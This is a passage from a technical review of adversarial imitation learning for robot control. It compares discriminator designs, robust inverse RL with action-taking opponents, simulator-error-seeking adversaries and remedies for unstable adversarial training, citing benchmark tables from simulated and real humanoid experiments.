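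The researchers trained controllers for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, and pushed it in simulation from four directions, changing its speed by 3 m/s each time. All methods used the same reinforcement learning setup, and AMP used joint movements derived from the same planned walks.

| Method | Stayed upright | Recovery time | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 5.5% | 10.52 s | 2.89 m/s |
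| ADP's features, fixed matching reward | 14.1% | 9.73 s | 2.68 m/s |
| AMP | 73.4% | 4.76 s | 1.30 m/s |
| ADP | 91.4% | 2.48 s | 0.84 m/s |

The second row gives the most direct evidence for using an adversarial critic. The method in that row uses the same features and data as ADP, but a fixed formula rewards the learner for being near the centre of each group of reference movements. Other non-adversarial rewards are possible, and the large gap between this method and ADP does not show that all of them would fail.

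Lee and colleagues also report the largest push that each controller survives at least 80% of the time, which is 115.5 newton-seconds for ADP and 99 for AMP. But the table also uses a push of 99 newton-seconds, and there AMP survived only 73.4% of the time, so the recovery figures are a safer basis for comparison.

ADP depended heavily on its inputs. Success fell to 30.5% without the foot-contact signals, 45.3% without momentum and 82.0% without foot forces. The length of the window mattered just as much:

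| Steps shown to the discriminator | Stayed upright |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1% |
| 4 | 49.2% |
| 8 | 91.4% |
| 16 | 33.6% |

One step is too short to show a change of footing. With one step, ADP did much worse than AMP, so physical quantities are not enough by themselves. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop at 16 steps to the larger input and to timing differences between the simplified robot and the full one, which a long window exposes. AMP may do better with recorded human movement, but the researchers did not test this. They also pushed the real robot, but only as a demonstration, without taking measurements.

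### Judging a robot by its joints alone

A critic can be useful with very little information. In *TAD* (trajectory-only adversarial distillation), Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter student model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The expert, or teacher, was a more capable model of the same design. The student could practise in a simulator, but it had only a fixed set of recordings of the teacher and no access to the teacher's scores for its own actions.

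The discriminator receives eight joint positions from a single moment, scaled in a fixed way, and no image, object position or action. Its training set contains 12,800 such samples from the teacher. The reward is the log density ratio, summed over a run. As the student learned to put objects on a plate, its success rate over 256 test runs rose from 26.2% to 76.6%. A method that used the teacher's probabilities for each action reached 81.6% with a fifth as many practice runs.

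An earlier version also gave the discriminator the student's actions. The discriminator's accuracy approached 99.8% within a few training steps, but the student's success rate stayed at 25.4%. Weakening the discriminator lowered its accuracy to 70–80% but did not help the student. Giving it only joint positions did not help at first either. With the same discriminator recipe and a learning rate 25 times higher, success reached 68.8%, and further training with more policy updates per batch produced the final result. A critic's reward can therefore fail because of how the policy learns from it, and a discriminator's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the policy will improve.

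The narrow input still has a drawback, because joint positions do not show where the object is. In one test run, the student put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and took it away. If success requires the object to be on the plate at the end of the run, the success rate falls from 76.6% to 58.6%, although the rate for the method with access to the teacher's probabilities falls by a similar amount, to 59.4%. Zhu and Wang tested one task and did not compare their method with cloning the same recordings.

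### Limiting what reaches the classifier

When the inputs are images, a designer cannot simply list the relevant measurements. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, instead limit how much information about each input the classifier can use. An encoder turns the input $x$ into a random code $z$, and the classifier receives only the code. Training keeps

$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(e(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\bigr)\bigr] \le I_c,$$

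where $e(z\mid x)$ is the distribution of codes for that input and $r(z)$ is a standard bell curve that is the same for every input. If the two were identical, the code would reveal nothing. The penalty for exceeding the limit $I_c$ rises until training respects it. Telling two equally common groups apart without error takes one bit, so a tighter limit forces the codes of expert and learner to overlap, and the classifier has to spend its small allowance on the most telling differences.

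Applying this to GAIL gives variational adversarial imitation learning (VAIL). The researchers trained a simulated humanoid on one recorded example of each movement and measured the average error in its joint angles, in radians. For comparison, the table includes a gradient penalty, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change.

| Movement | GAIL | GAIL with gradient penalty | VAIL | VAIL with gradient penalty | Hand-written reward |
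|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Cartwheel | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Dance | 1.31 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Run | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Spin kick | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

VAIL also learned to run from a video of a simulated runner, but GAIL did not. VAIL's discriminator responded mainly to the pixels around the body, while the responses of GAIL's discriminator showed less structure. VAIL's bottleneck also helped AIRL's rewards transfer. In a maze with two inner walls, mirrored after training, a new learner scored −0.2 with AIRL's reward, 74.0 when AIRL used the bottleneck, and 156.5 when it also used the gradient penalty. The expert scored 153.2.

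A bottleneck limits the amount of information but not its kind. Żołna and colleagues point out that an irrelevant feature may be the easiest one to use, in which case stronger general regularisation makes the problem worse. In their block-lifting task, the discriminator has to read the red block's position from the image, so no general limit on reading positions can stop it from using the other two blocks' positions.

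Their remedy requires some knowledge of what is irrelevant. They collect images from both sides from before the task begins, by default the first ten frames of each run. If the discriminator classifies at least half of these correctly, training reverses the discriminator's loss on them, which pushes it to stop using whatever cue it was relying on. With the two extra blocks present, this raised the best score in the first 12 hours from about 30 to about 180 out of 200. Both versions also trained on randomly altered images, without which the remedy scored only about 10.

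*Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2021) uses a similar idea when the expert and learner have different bodies or surroundings. Its discriminator turns each image into a code and classifies the last four codes together. A separate network estimates how much information each code carries about whether it came from the expert's or the learner's environment. Training keeps this information close to zero on recordings where neither side attempts the task, but allows up to just under one bit on the demonstrations and the learner's attempts, because a stricter limit would also remove the difference between good and bad performance.

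The table gives results for cases where both body and appearance differed, scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 1. Each score is the best reached so far in training, which makes unstable methods look better than they are.

| Task | No constraints | Both constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.25 | 0.71 |
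| Pushing an object | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Striking an object | 0.50 | 0.92 |

On Reacher with no differences between the two sides, the constraints were unnecessary and lowered the score only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.97. They can fail if the discriminator encodes forbidden information in a form the estimating network does not detect, so Cetin and Celiktutan train two such networks and use the higher estimate.

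### Critics built from generative models

Other work gives the critic more capacity by using a generative model. An ordinary discriminator only has to find a boundary between two groups, while a generative model learns what the data in each group look like. DRAIL (Lai and colleagues) builds its critic from a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data. *FM-IRL* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses flow matching, in which a network learns the velocity that carries random noise to a data point along a straight line.

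To score a state-action pair $x$, FM-IRL draws noise $x_0$, picks a point $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + tx$ on the line between them, and asks how badly the network $v$ predicts the velocity $x - x_0$:

$$\mathrm{Dist}(x\mid c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,x_0}\bigl\|v(x_t,t\mid c) - (x-x_0)\bigr\|^2.$$

The label $c$ sets whether the network treats the pair as the expert's or the learner's. A small error means the pair is typical of that group. FM-IRL converts the errors under the two labels into a probability $D$ and uses the log density ratio as the reward. The reward simplifies to the error under the learner's label minus the error under the expert's, so it is high for pairs that are typical of the expert and unusual for the learner.

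Wan and colleagues compared several critics on six simulated tasks. The first four rows give success rates and the last two give average returns.

| Task | GAIL | VAIL | DRAIL | FM-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant walking to a goal | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Maze | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Rotating a cube in the hand | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Picking up a block | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
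| Hopper | 2,922 | 2,878 | 3,183 | 3,359 |
| Walker | 1,698 | 1,157 | 3,123 | 4,164 |

DRAIL beat GAIL on five of the six tasks, which supports the case for richer critics. VAIL beat GAIL on only two, so the bottleneck's large gains on acrobatic movement do not extend to every task. FM-IRL scored highest of the four on every task, but not only because of its critic. The same flow model also generates expert-like actions, and the learner is penalized for departing from them. Removing that penalty made the block-picking results worse.

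Wan and colleagues added the penalty because a flexible critic can overfit the demonstrations and give misleading rewards in unfamiliar states. Extra capacity also doesn't ensure that a critic picks up the differences that matter, and these tests, which used experts trained in the same simulators, contained few irrelevant cues. FM-IRL also needs a reasonably good expert. When the walker's expert had a return of 265, FM-IRL reached 99, while a policy that cloned the same data with a diffusion model reached 247. When the expert's return was 1,966, FM-IRL reached 2,093 and the better of two cloned policies reached 1,342.

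## Adversaries that perturb the environment

The critics described so far act on the learner's reward. Another kind of adversary instead changes what happens after an action. The idea comes from robust reinforcement learning, which assumes that the designer knows the reward but not the exact environment. Morimoto and Doya adapted it from control theory in 2005 as a game in which an agent looks for the best control input while an opponent looks for the worst disturbance. A policy that does well against this opponent should also work under milder disturbances.

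An opponent that steers the toy car on one step in ten, chosen at random, does slightly more harm than the crosswind in the first section. It can keep the car at the edge as well as push it out of the centre, so the policy that turns back from the edge earns 9.10, compared with 9.17 under the crosswind.

### When expert and learner live under different dynamics

In imitation learning, the reward is unknown as well. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies an expert and a learner whose environments differ only in transition dynamics, as when two drivers have cars that handle differently. The expert acts optimally in its own environment. The learner knows how often the expert visits each state but not the expert's dynamics, and it can practise only in its own environment.

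The learner tries to match how often the expert visits each state and ignores the expert's actions. Matching both would require copying the expert's policy, which generally leads to different states under different dynamics. The learned reward also depends only on the state, as in AIRL's transfer theorem. Among the policies that match the expert's visits, the learner chooses the most random one.

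Sometimes no such policy exists. If the learner's car skids and the expert's never does, the learner may be unable to avoid states that the expert never visits. When a match is possible, Viano and colleagues bound the cost of the mismatch. Let $T_L(s'\mid s,a)$ and $T_E(s'\mid s,a)$ be the transition probabilities in the two environments, and let

$$d = \max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\bigl|T_L(s'\mid s,a) - T_E(s'\mid s,a)\bigr|,$$

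which lies between 0 and 2. Compare this learner with an ideal one whose expert shared its environment. Their true returns in the learner's environment differ by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest size of the reward in any state. The proof is short. Each learner reproduces its own expert's visits, so it earns what that expert earns. The gap between the learners is therefore the gap between the best possible returns in the two environments, and an older theorem bounds that gap.

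Viano and colleagues suggest using the bound to decide how accurate a simulator of the expert's environment must be. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards no larger than 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 point requires $d$ below 0.011. The simulator can then assign only about half a percent of the probability to the wrong next states.

### Copying the expert's bad luck

Their smallest example has three states. The agent starts in a state with no reward and chooses once between two actions. Action 1 leads to a good state, where the reward is 1 at every later step, and action 2 leads to a bad state, where the reward is −1 at every later step. Action 1 leads to the bad state 10% of the time, but only in the expert's environment. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted return from the start is $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$ if the agent reaches the good state and −9 if it reaches the bad state.

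The expert always chooses action 1 and earns $0.9\times 9 - 0.1\times 9 = 7.2$. The learner's environment has no slip, so always choosing action 1 would earn 9.0. But an ordinary learner has to match the expert's state visits, which include the bad state in one run out of ten. It can reach that state only by deliberately choosing action 2 one time in ten, so it also earns 7.2. A discriminator that receives only states would not detect a problem, because the learner's visits match the expert's exactly.

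The mismatch $d$ is 0.2 in this example, so the bound allows a loss of 18. That is ten times the actual loss of 1.8 and equals the difference between the best and worst returns possible here. Viano and colleagues call their bound tight because the actual loss is also proportional to $d$. But the actual loss grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the bound grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the example does not show that the bound is tight for long tasks.

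### An opponent who takes over the action

Their remedy is to match the expert's visits under the worst dynamics in a set around the learner's own. Each member has the form $\alpha T_L + (1-\alpha)\bar T$, where $\bar T$ can be any dynamics and the designer chooses $\alpha$, a number up to 1.

Searching over all possible dynamics is difficult, so the algorithm models the worst-case dynamics as an opponent that chooses actions in the learner's environment. At each step, the environment carries out the learner's action with probability $\alpha$ and the opponent's with probability $1-\alpha$. This needs only one simulator, but it excludes disturbances that the available actions cannot cause, such as a burst tyre when the opponent can only steer the car.

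Training repeats three updates:

1. **Reward.** Compute how often the mixture of learner and opponent visits each state. Lower the reward of states that the mixture visits more often than the expert, and raise the reward of states that it visits less often.
2. **Learner.** Find the best policy for this reward, with a bonus for randomness, on the assumption that the opponent always does its worst.
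3. **Opponent.** In each state, choose the action with the lowest expected value.

The second and third updates share one calculation. If the learner chooses $a$ and the opponent chooses $b$, the value of the pair is

$$Q(s,a,b) = r(s) + \gamma\bigl[\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T_L(s,a)}V(s') + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T_L(s,b)}V(s')\bigr],$$

$$V(s) = \ln\sum_a \exp\bigl(\min_b Q(s,a,b)\bigr).$$

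The algorithm alternates between these two formulas until the values converge. The learner then chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\min_b Q(s,a,b))$. After training, the learner acts without the adversary.

In the three-state example, the opponent always chooses action 2. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the mixture reaches the good state with probability $0.9p$, where $p$ is the learner's probability of choosing action 1. Matching the expert's 90% requires $p = 1$. The opponent's actions account for the expert's slips, so the learner no longer has to imitate them and earns the full 9.0 by always choosing action 1.

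| $\alpha$ | Learner's probability of action 1 | Learner's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no opponent) | 0.90 | 7.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 8.05 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9.00 |

For $\alpha$ below 0.9, no exact match exists, because the opponent causes more failures than the expert suffered.

The choice of $\alpha$ is an assumption about why the expert ended up in the bad state. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.9 attributes the visits to the environment, and setting it to 1 attributes them to the expert's own choices. The demonstrations cannot be used to determine which is right, because an expert who never slipped but deliberately chose the bad state one time in ten would produce the same visits.

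The robust method has a weaker general guarantee than ordinary matching. Its bound has an extra term, $2(1-\alpha)R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, which brings the total in the example to 38 although the actual loss is zero. Support for the method therefore comes from examples like this one and from experiments.

### Grid worlds and the cost of too strong an opponent

Viano and colleagues tested the method on five grid worlds with four moves per square. The noise was the probability that a move failed and the agent landed on a random square. It ranged from 0 to 20% in the expert's environment and from 0 to 10% in the learner's. As the expert's environment became noisier than the learner's, the return of ordinary IRL fell steadily, while that of the robust version stayed closer to the return of a policy trained on the true reward. When the expert's environment was less noisy, both generally did well.

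The opponent was limited to four moves and could not throw the agent across the grid, so it only roughly modeled the actual noise. The method still helped, but the main comparisons use the best of four values of $\alpha$, and a designer who cannot test against the true reward would not know which to pick.

An opponent stronger than the mismatch requires can make the learned policy worse. With 5% noise in the learner's environment, $\alpha = 0.95$ performed well until the expert's noise passed 10%, and $\alpha = 0.9$ until it passed 15%. Where both opponents were strong enough to cover the mismatch, the weaker one ($\alpha = 0.95$) produced the better policy. With little noise in the expert's environment, the robust method could also do slightly worse than ordinary IRL. Viano and colleagues recommend setting $1-\alpha$ to about $d/2$, which requires at least a rough estimate of the expert's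 dynamics.

### Training in a flawed simulator

Robotics often poses the reverse problem, in which the learner trains in an inaccurate simulator but has to perform in the expert's real environment. *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by combining the opponent with a discriminator. The demonstrations record states but not actions, so the discriminator receives pairs of successive states. It learns to distinguish the expert's transitions from those that the learner and opponent produce together in the simulator. The learner adjusts its policy to raise the discriminator's reward, $-\ln(1-D)$, and the opponent adjusts its own policy to lower it.

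The experiments used five simulated control tasks, including HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, with ten demonstrations each. The standard version of each task served as the real environment, and the training simulator had between half and twice the correct body mass or joint friction. With a suitable $\alpha$, the robust method transferred better than the same method without an opponent. Its policies also performed better when the mass or friction changed again at test time.

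They chose $\alpha$ by running the finished policies in the real environment and keeping the best of eight values. One of these values was 1, which means no opponent, so the selected version was unlikely to do much worse than the baseline. They checked for bias from this selection in a simpler grid task and report finding none. Testing a few finished policies takes far less interaction with the real environment than training there, but the method still needed some access to an environment it was supposed to do without. They suggest estimating the mismatch in advance by running a safe policy in both environments and comparing the results.

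### Several experts under different dynamics

A designer can choose a few environments that cover the expected range instead of training an opponent. RIME, the method in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (Chae, Han and colleagues, 2022), does this. In the simplest case, it uses two environments, one with half normal gravity and the other with 1.5 times normal gravity. Each has its own expert, and the learner practises in both.

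RIME trains a discriminator $D_{ij}$ for every pairing of a practice environment $i$ with an expert $j$. For each action the learner takes in environment $i$, the reward is

$$\min_j\bigl[-\ln(1-D_{ij}(s,a))\bigr],$$

so the expert that the learner resembles least at that moment sets the reward. The learner does best with actions that every expert might plausibly have taken. The derivation requires a correction for how often learner and expert visit each state, but Chae and colleagues found that leaving it out made almost no difference on most tasks.

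The table gives the average return and, after the slash, the lowest return over 21 gravity settings between 50% and 150% of normal. "One choice per environment" uses the learner's average behaviour in an environment to pick the least-matched expert, instead of picking one at each action. "Pooled GAIL" uses one discriminator for all the experts' combined data.

| Method | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
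|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | 2,887 / 2,332 | 4,577 / 4,261 | 4,269 / 3,712 | 4,402 / 3,910 |
| One choice per environment | 2,020 / 1,354 | 4,467 / 3,869 | 3,854 / 3,353 | 3,788 / 2,715 |
| Pooled GAIL | 1,798 / 959 | 3,287 / 1,257 | 3,689 / 2,998 | 3,614 / 2,857 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1,130 / 649 | 971 / 313 | 1,300 / −18 | 2,334 / 1,989 |

RIME's advantage is clearest in the worst settings. On Hopper, adding a third environment with normal gravity removed much of this advantage. Pooled GAIL's return rose to 2,905 on average and 2,290 at worst, compared with 3,164 and 2,316 for RIME. On Walker, pooled GAIL's worst return was still much lower than RIME's, at 2,544 compared with 4,821. In another test, gravity and mass both varied, and RIME trained only on the four extreme combinations. Its lowest return on Hopper was 2,431, compared with 712 for pooled GAIL.

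Training under varied dynamics seems to matter as much as having varied demonstrations. When the learner had several experts but trained only under normal conditions, it became more robust than ordinary GAIL, but Chae and colleagues still considered its performance unsatisfactory. The full method requires a separate expert for each environment, with 50 recorded runs from each in these tests, while training against Viano and colleagues' opponent requires only one expert.

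### Finding where a simulator is wrong

All of these methods protect a policy against errors in its training environment. One can also use an adversary to find and correct these errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) applies this idea to simulators learned from data. A reinforcement learning agent trained in such a simulator tends to exploit the simulator's mistakes. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which the agent then learns to visit repeatedly.

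Their ideal simulator solves

$$\min_{\hat M}\;\max_{\pi}\;\bigl|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M)\bigr|,$$

where $V_\pi(M)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $V_\pi(\hat M)$ is its predicted return in the simulator. The adversary looks for the policy whose return the simulator predicts worst. There are no expert demonstrations, and in the main analysis the reward is known.

Searching directly for this policy is hard, so Dann and colleagues first measure errors one step at a time. They train a critic $f(s,a,s')$ to score real next states higher than simulated ones, while limiting how quickly the score can change from one state to another. The largest possible difference in average score under this limit is the Wasserstein distance $e(s,a)$ between the real and simulated outcomes.

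The error $e(s,a)$ then becomes the reward at each step for an agent in the real environment, which learns to go where the simulator's errors are largest. If $V^*_{\text{err}}$ is the highest return this agent can earn, the simulator's estimate of any policy's value is off by at most $\gamma L V^*_{\text{err}}$, where $L$ limits how sharply a policy's value can change from one state to the next. Training alternates between updating the critic, improving the simulator and collecting new data with this agent.

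Dann and colleagues call this result a duality, but the theorem shows only that a small $V^*_{\text{err}}$ guarantees accurate returns. A large $V^*_{\text{err}}$ may come from errors that don't affect any return. In one of their examples, a television in the background displays random static. A simulator that omits the static can still predict every return correctly, but its Wasserstein error would be large in front of the screen, and an error-seeking agent would waste time there.

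In experiments on five simulated control tasks, the initial data contained too few examples of difficult situations, such as a foot hitting the ground or a joint reaching its limit. The adversarial method cut the prediction error in these situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2 compared with a simulator fitted to the initial data in the usual way. On Hopper, the error fell from 0.140 to 0.075. The average error over all situations also fell on four tasks but rose on Pendulum, from 0.055 to 0.076. The ordinary simulator never received the extra data the adversary collected, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of better data from that of the new training loss.

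In a second experiment, each method had a million steps in the real environment to learn a simulator, and a new policy then trained entirely inside that simulator. The policy trained with the adversarial method earned close to the best possible return in the real environment on all four tasks (two cart-pole tasks, a pendulum and a reaching arm), while the baseline's policy failed on three. This baseline did collect its own data, but its agent pursued the task's reward, which probably kept the agent away from situations that a new policy might later exploit. The tasks are small, and the baseline again differed from the adversarial method in both its data and its training loss.

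### Comparing these adversaries with a discriminator

| Adversary | What it controls | Failure it guards against | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | The learner's reward | Behaving differently from the expert during training | Demonstrations and practice |
| Action-taking opponent | Some of the actions carried out | Relying on one exact set of dynamics | A simulator and a value for $\alpha$ |
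| Error-seeking agent | Where to collect real data | Exploiting a simulator's mistakes | Access to the real environment |

A discriminator evaluates behaviour only under the dynamics it encounters in training. If those dynamics are wrong, a better discriminator may just make the learner copy the expert's bad luck more exactly, as in the three-state example. An opponent has no information about what the expert wants, so it cannot identify harmful disturbances without a reward from some other source.

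Viano and colleagues' 2022 method combines the two. As a result, the discriminator compares the expert with the mixture of learner and opponent, and never evaluates the learner's policy on its own, even though that is the policy the robot will use. The method also trains three networks against one another, so training can cycle in more ways.

A designer with some access to the real environment could first use the error-seeking agent to improve the simulator, then run robust imitation inside it. The simulator's remaining error would help set the opponent's strength. For environments with discrete states, Dann and colleagues describe a version of their critic that measures total variation distance, which is half the sum of absolute differences in transition probabilities. The largest value of this distance over all states and actions is $d/2$, the strength Viano and colleagues recommend for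 the opponent. In practice, the critic estimates an average over the collected data, which can be much smaller than the maximum. None of these papers tests the full combination.

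## Why adversarial training becomes unstable and how it is steadied

In an adversarial game, each player trains against the other's current behaviour, so its training target moves whenever the opponent changes, whereas the target in supervised learning stays fixed. Training can fail in four ways, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, extra critic updates make the critic harder to exploit but more likely to become overconfident.

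| Failure | What happens | Common remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Learner and critic circle the solution without settling | Penalties on the critic, modified updates |
| Overconfident discriminator | It separates the two groups so well that its rewards carry little information | Regularisation, expert and learner data that overlap |
| Forgetting | The critic stops penalising an old mistake, and the learner returns to it | Replay buffers |
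| Exploited critic | The learner finds bad behaviour that a weak critic scores highly | More critic updates, small policy steps, clipped rewards |

### Cycling around the solution

Let $x$ be the learner's distance in metres to the right of the expert's driving line, with negative values to the left, and let $y$ be the critic's penalty per metre. The learner changes $x$ to lower the product $xy$, and the critic changes $y$ to raise it. The solution is $x = y = 0$, where the learner is on the expert's line and the penalty is zero.

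Suppose the learner starts one metre to the right and the charge starts at zero. The critic raises the charge, and the learner moves left. The charge is highest when the learner reaches the expert's line, so the learner overshoots. The critic then has to reverse the charge's sign, and the learner overshoots again from the other side. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found this pattern in a generative adversarial network (GAN) with one parameter per player, which becomes the $xy$ game under the simplest loss.

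If both players move at once with step size $h$, the new positions are $x - hy$ and $y + hx$, and the squared distance from the solution becomes

$$(x-hy)^2 + (y+hx)^2 = (1+h^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

With $h = 0.1$, the distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$ at each step, or about 145-fold over 1,000 steps. Smaller steps only slow the growth. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes that this game diverges at any learning rate. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) explains why geometrically. Infinitely small steps would trace a circle, but a step of any nonzero length follows the tangent and ends outside the circle.

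Taking turns stops the growth but not the circling. An "optimistic" update goes further by using twice the current gradient minus the previous one, as a guess at where the opponent is heading. Another option is to subtract a penalty of $\tfrac{c}{2}y^2$ from the critic's objective, which makes the critic's new position $y + h(x - cy)$. For $c$ up to 2, the distance then changes in the long run by a factor of $\sqrt{1 - hc + h^2}$ per step.

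| Method, with $h = 0.1$ | Distance after 1,000 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| Both players move at once | 145 |
| Players take turns | About 1, still circling |
| Optimistic updates | 0.006 |
| Both move at once, critic's penalty $c = 1$ | Practically zero |

The penalty shrinks the distance only if $c$ is greater than the step size $h$, so with a step of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.05, the distance still grows. A very large penalty shrinks the distance slowly because the critic barely responds to the learner. At the same step size, the distance falls by only 1% per step with $c = 10$, compared with 4.6% with $c = 1$.

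A penalty can also move the solution. Suppose the learner gets a bonus of 0.5 for each metre to the right. The critic must then subtract 0.5 per metre to keep it on the expert's line, but the penalty pulls the amount subtracted towards zero. With $c = 1$, the game settles with the learner half a metre off the line. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) therefore guarantees only an approximate solution when a small penalty is used to stop the cycling, unless the penalty happens to be centred on the exact solution.

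The randomness bonus in GAIL has a similar effect. In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) modeled GAIL's training as a system of differential equations and found that it cannot settle at the point where the policy matches the expert and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. At that point, the constant output gives the policy no reason to prefer any action, so the bonus alone pushes it away from the expert. Removing the bonus would fix this, but the policy would explore less.

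Their alternative adds a correction to the policy and a term that pulls the discriminator's output towards one half. They prove that training then converges from nearby starting points, but only in a simplified one-step problem, and the policy correction requires the expert's exact action probabilities. The practical method adds a regularisation term to GAIL's loss. With four demonstrations on each of five simulated control tasks, it sped up training and reduced the swings in return.

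### Penalising steep discriminators

In the one-parameter GAN, the critic is a straight line with slope $y$, so the penalty on $y^2$ discourages the critic's output from changing sharply with its input. A gradient penalty does the same for a neural network critic. It adds the squared length of the gradient of the critic's output with respect to its input, measured at sampled data points, to the critic's loss. The critic then pushes the learner less strongly as the learner approaches the expert, so the learner is less likely to overshoot.

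Mescheder and colleagues prove that GANs with this penalty, or with noise added to the discriminator's inputs, converge if they start close enough to the solution. Without either, a GAN has this guarantee only when the data spread through the whole input space instead of lying on a thin surface within it. Demonstrations often don't meet this condition. A deterministic expert takes one action in each state, so its state-action pairs lie on such a surface, and the expert's data alone don't push the discriminator to flatten its output in directions that lead off the surface.

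The popular gradient penalty for Wasserstein GANs pulls the gradient's length towards 1 instead of 0, and Mescheder and colleagues show that training with it can fail to converge. In imitation learning, though, Orsini and colleagues found that a target of 1 worked slightly better than 0 in most environments. The exception was a hammering task with human demonstrations, where 0 worked much better. A proof of convergence near the solution is evidently a limited guide to which target trains well from the start.

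### When the discriminator is too confident

Suppose the discriminator separates expert and learner almost perfectly, giving one of the learner's actions a 0.002 probability of being the expert's and a worse action 0.001. GAIL's rewards are then about 0.002 and 0.001, and noise in the estimated returns will hide the difference. If the reward is the log density ratio instead, the difference is 0.69, but both rewards are below −6, so the learner's incentive to end the episode early may outweigh its incentive to choose the better action.

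Overconfidence can also produce rewards that are too high. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe discriminators that give poor behaviour a score near one early in training. At $D = 0.999$, GAIL's reward is 6.9, ten times its value when the policy matches the expert perfectly, so a few such errors can dominate a policy update. A bounded reward limits their effect. When Chirra and colleagues trained the simulated HalfCheetah with their bounded DAIL reward, the policy's actions became about as consistent as those of an agent trained on the true reward, but the actions stayed more random under GAIL's reward.

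Bounds and penalties leave in place the differences that make classification easy. In motion imitation, many of these differences come from the expert data. Software usually fits recorded human movement to a robot's skeleton, and in the resulting motion the feet may slide or pass through the floor, or the robot may move in ways its motors cannot produce. A discriminator can use these errors to identify the expert data, however well the trained robot moves.

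*PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), short for parallel-policy distribution matching, takes its expert samples from a policy instead of from those recordings. It trains two policies side by side in the same simulator. The tracking policy, which supplies the expert samples, earns rewards for following the recording frame by frame. The task policy earns a task reward, plus a discriminator's reward for visiting the same states as the tracking policy. The expert samples obey the robot's physics, and they vary because the tracking policy adds random noise to its actions. Only the task policy runs on the real robot, without the recording as an input.

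To test the effect of the noise, Zhang and colleagues froze a well-trained tracking policy and varied the standard deviation of its action noise from 0 to 0.1. The task policy's noise was 0.05. With no noise in the tracking policy, the discriminator's scores for the two groups first came together and then separated sharply, as in AMP, the motion-prior method described earlier. With matching noise of 0.05, both scores stayed close to zero and the loss was about 0.69, the value expected from random guessing. The discriminator also relied on many input features, rather than the few it used without noise. Like the input noise in Mescheder and colleagues' proof, the action noise makes the two groups overlap.

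The steadiest discriminator did not produce the best policy. The task policy followed the movement most accurately with noise of 0.03, and at 0.1 the tracking policy failed every time. Another test also rewarded the tracking policy for resembling the task policy. When this became its only reward, both policies failed because they matched each other but no longer followed the recording. Yet the average discriminator reward stayed at about 0.69, which is what GAIL's reward gives for a perfect match. Sohm and colleagues also had a stable discriminator loss in their table-game experiment, but their policy played poorly. Smooth training curves are therefore weak evidence of good imitation.

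Zhang and colleagues compared PDM with AMP on 12 movement clips for three simulated bodies, using about two billion training samples and three random seeds. They also tested AMP-Rollout, which replaces the human recording with one noise-free run by a trained tracking policy.

| Method | Clips with lower tracking error than AMP | Clips with a smaller gap in discriminator scores than AMP |
|---|---|---|
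| AMP-Rollout | 6 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| PDM | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Errors decreased most for cartwheels and kicks, where AMP-Rollout was the most accurate method. The running and walking clips were already within the robots' abilities, and physically correct data helped little there. PDM's large effect on the discriminator therefore led to only a modest improvement in copying single movements.

It seems to matter more when the policy also has a task. In simulated walking, PDM used less mechanical work per kilogram per metre than AMP at all three speeds tested: 1.83 against 3.74 joules at 0.5 m/s, 1.98 against 2.66 at 1 m/s, and 2.72 against 3.03 at 1.5 m/s. On a real 42-kilogram humanoid, PDM's policies walked, crawled, climbed stairs without sensing them, got up after falls and performed a forward flip. One policy climbed a 0.56-metre box after training with a recording of a 0.40-metre climb,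 although the simulated boxes in training varied in height. With the same simple task rewards, AMP failed at box climbing, getting up and the flip in simulation.

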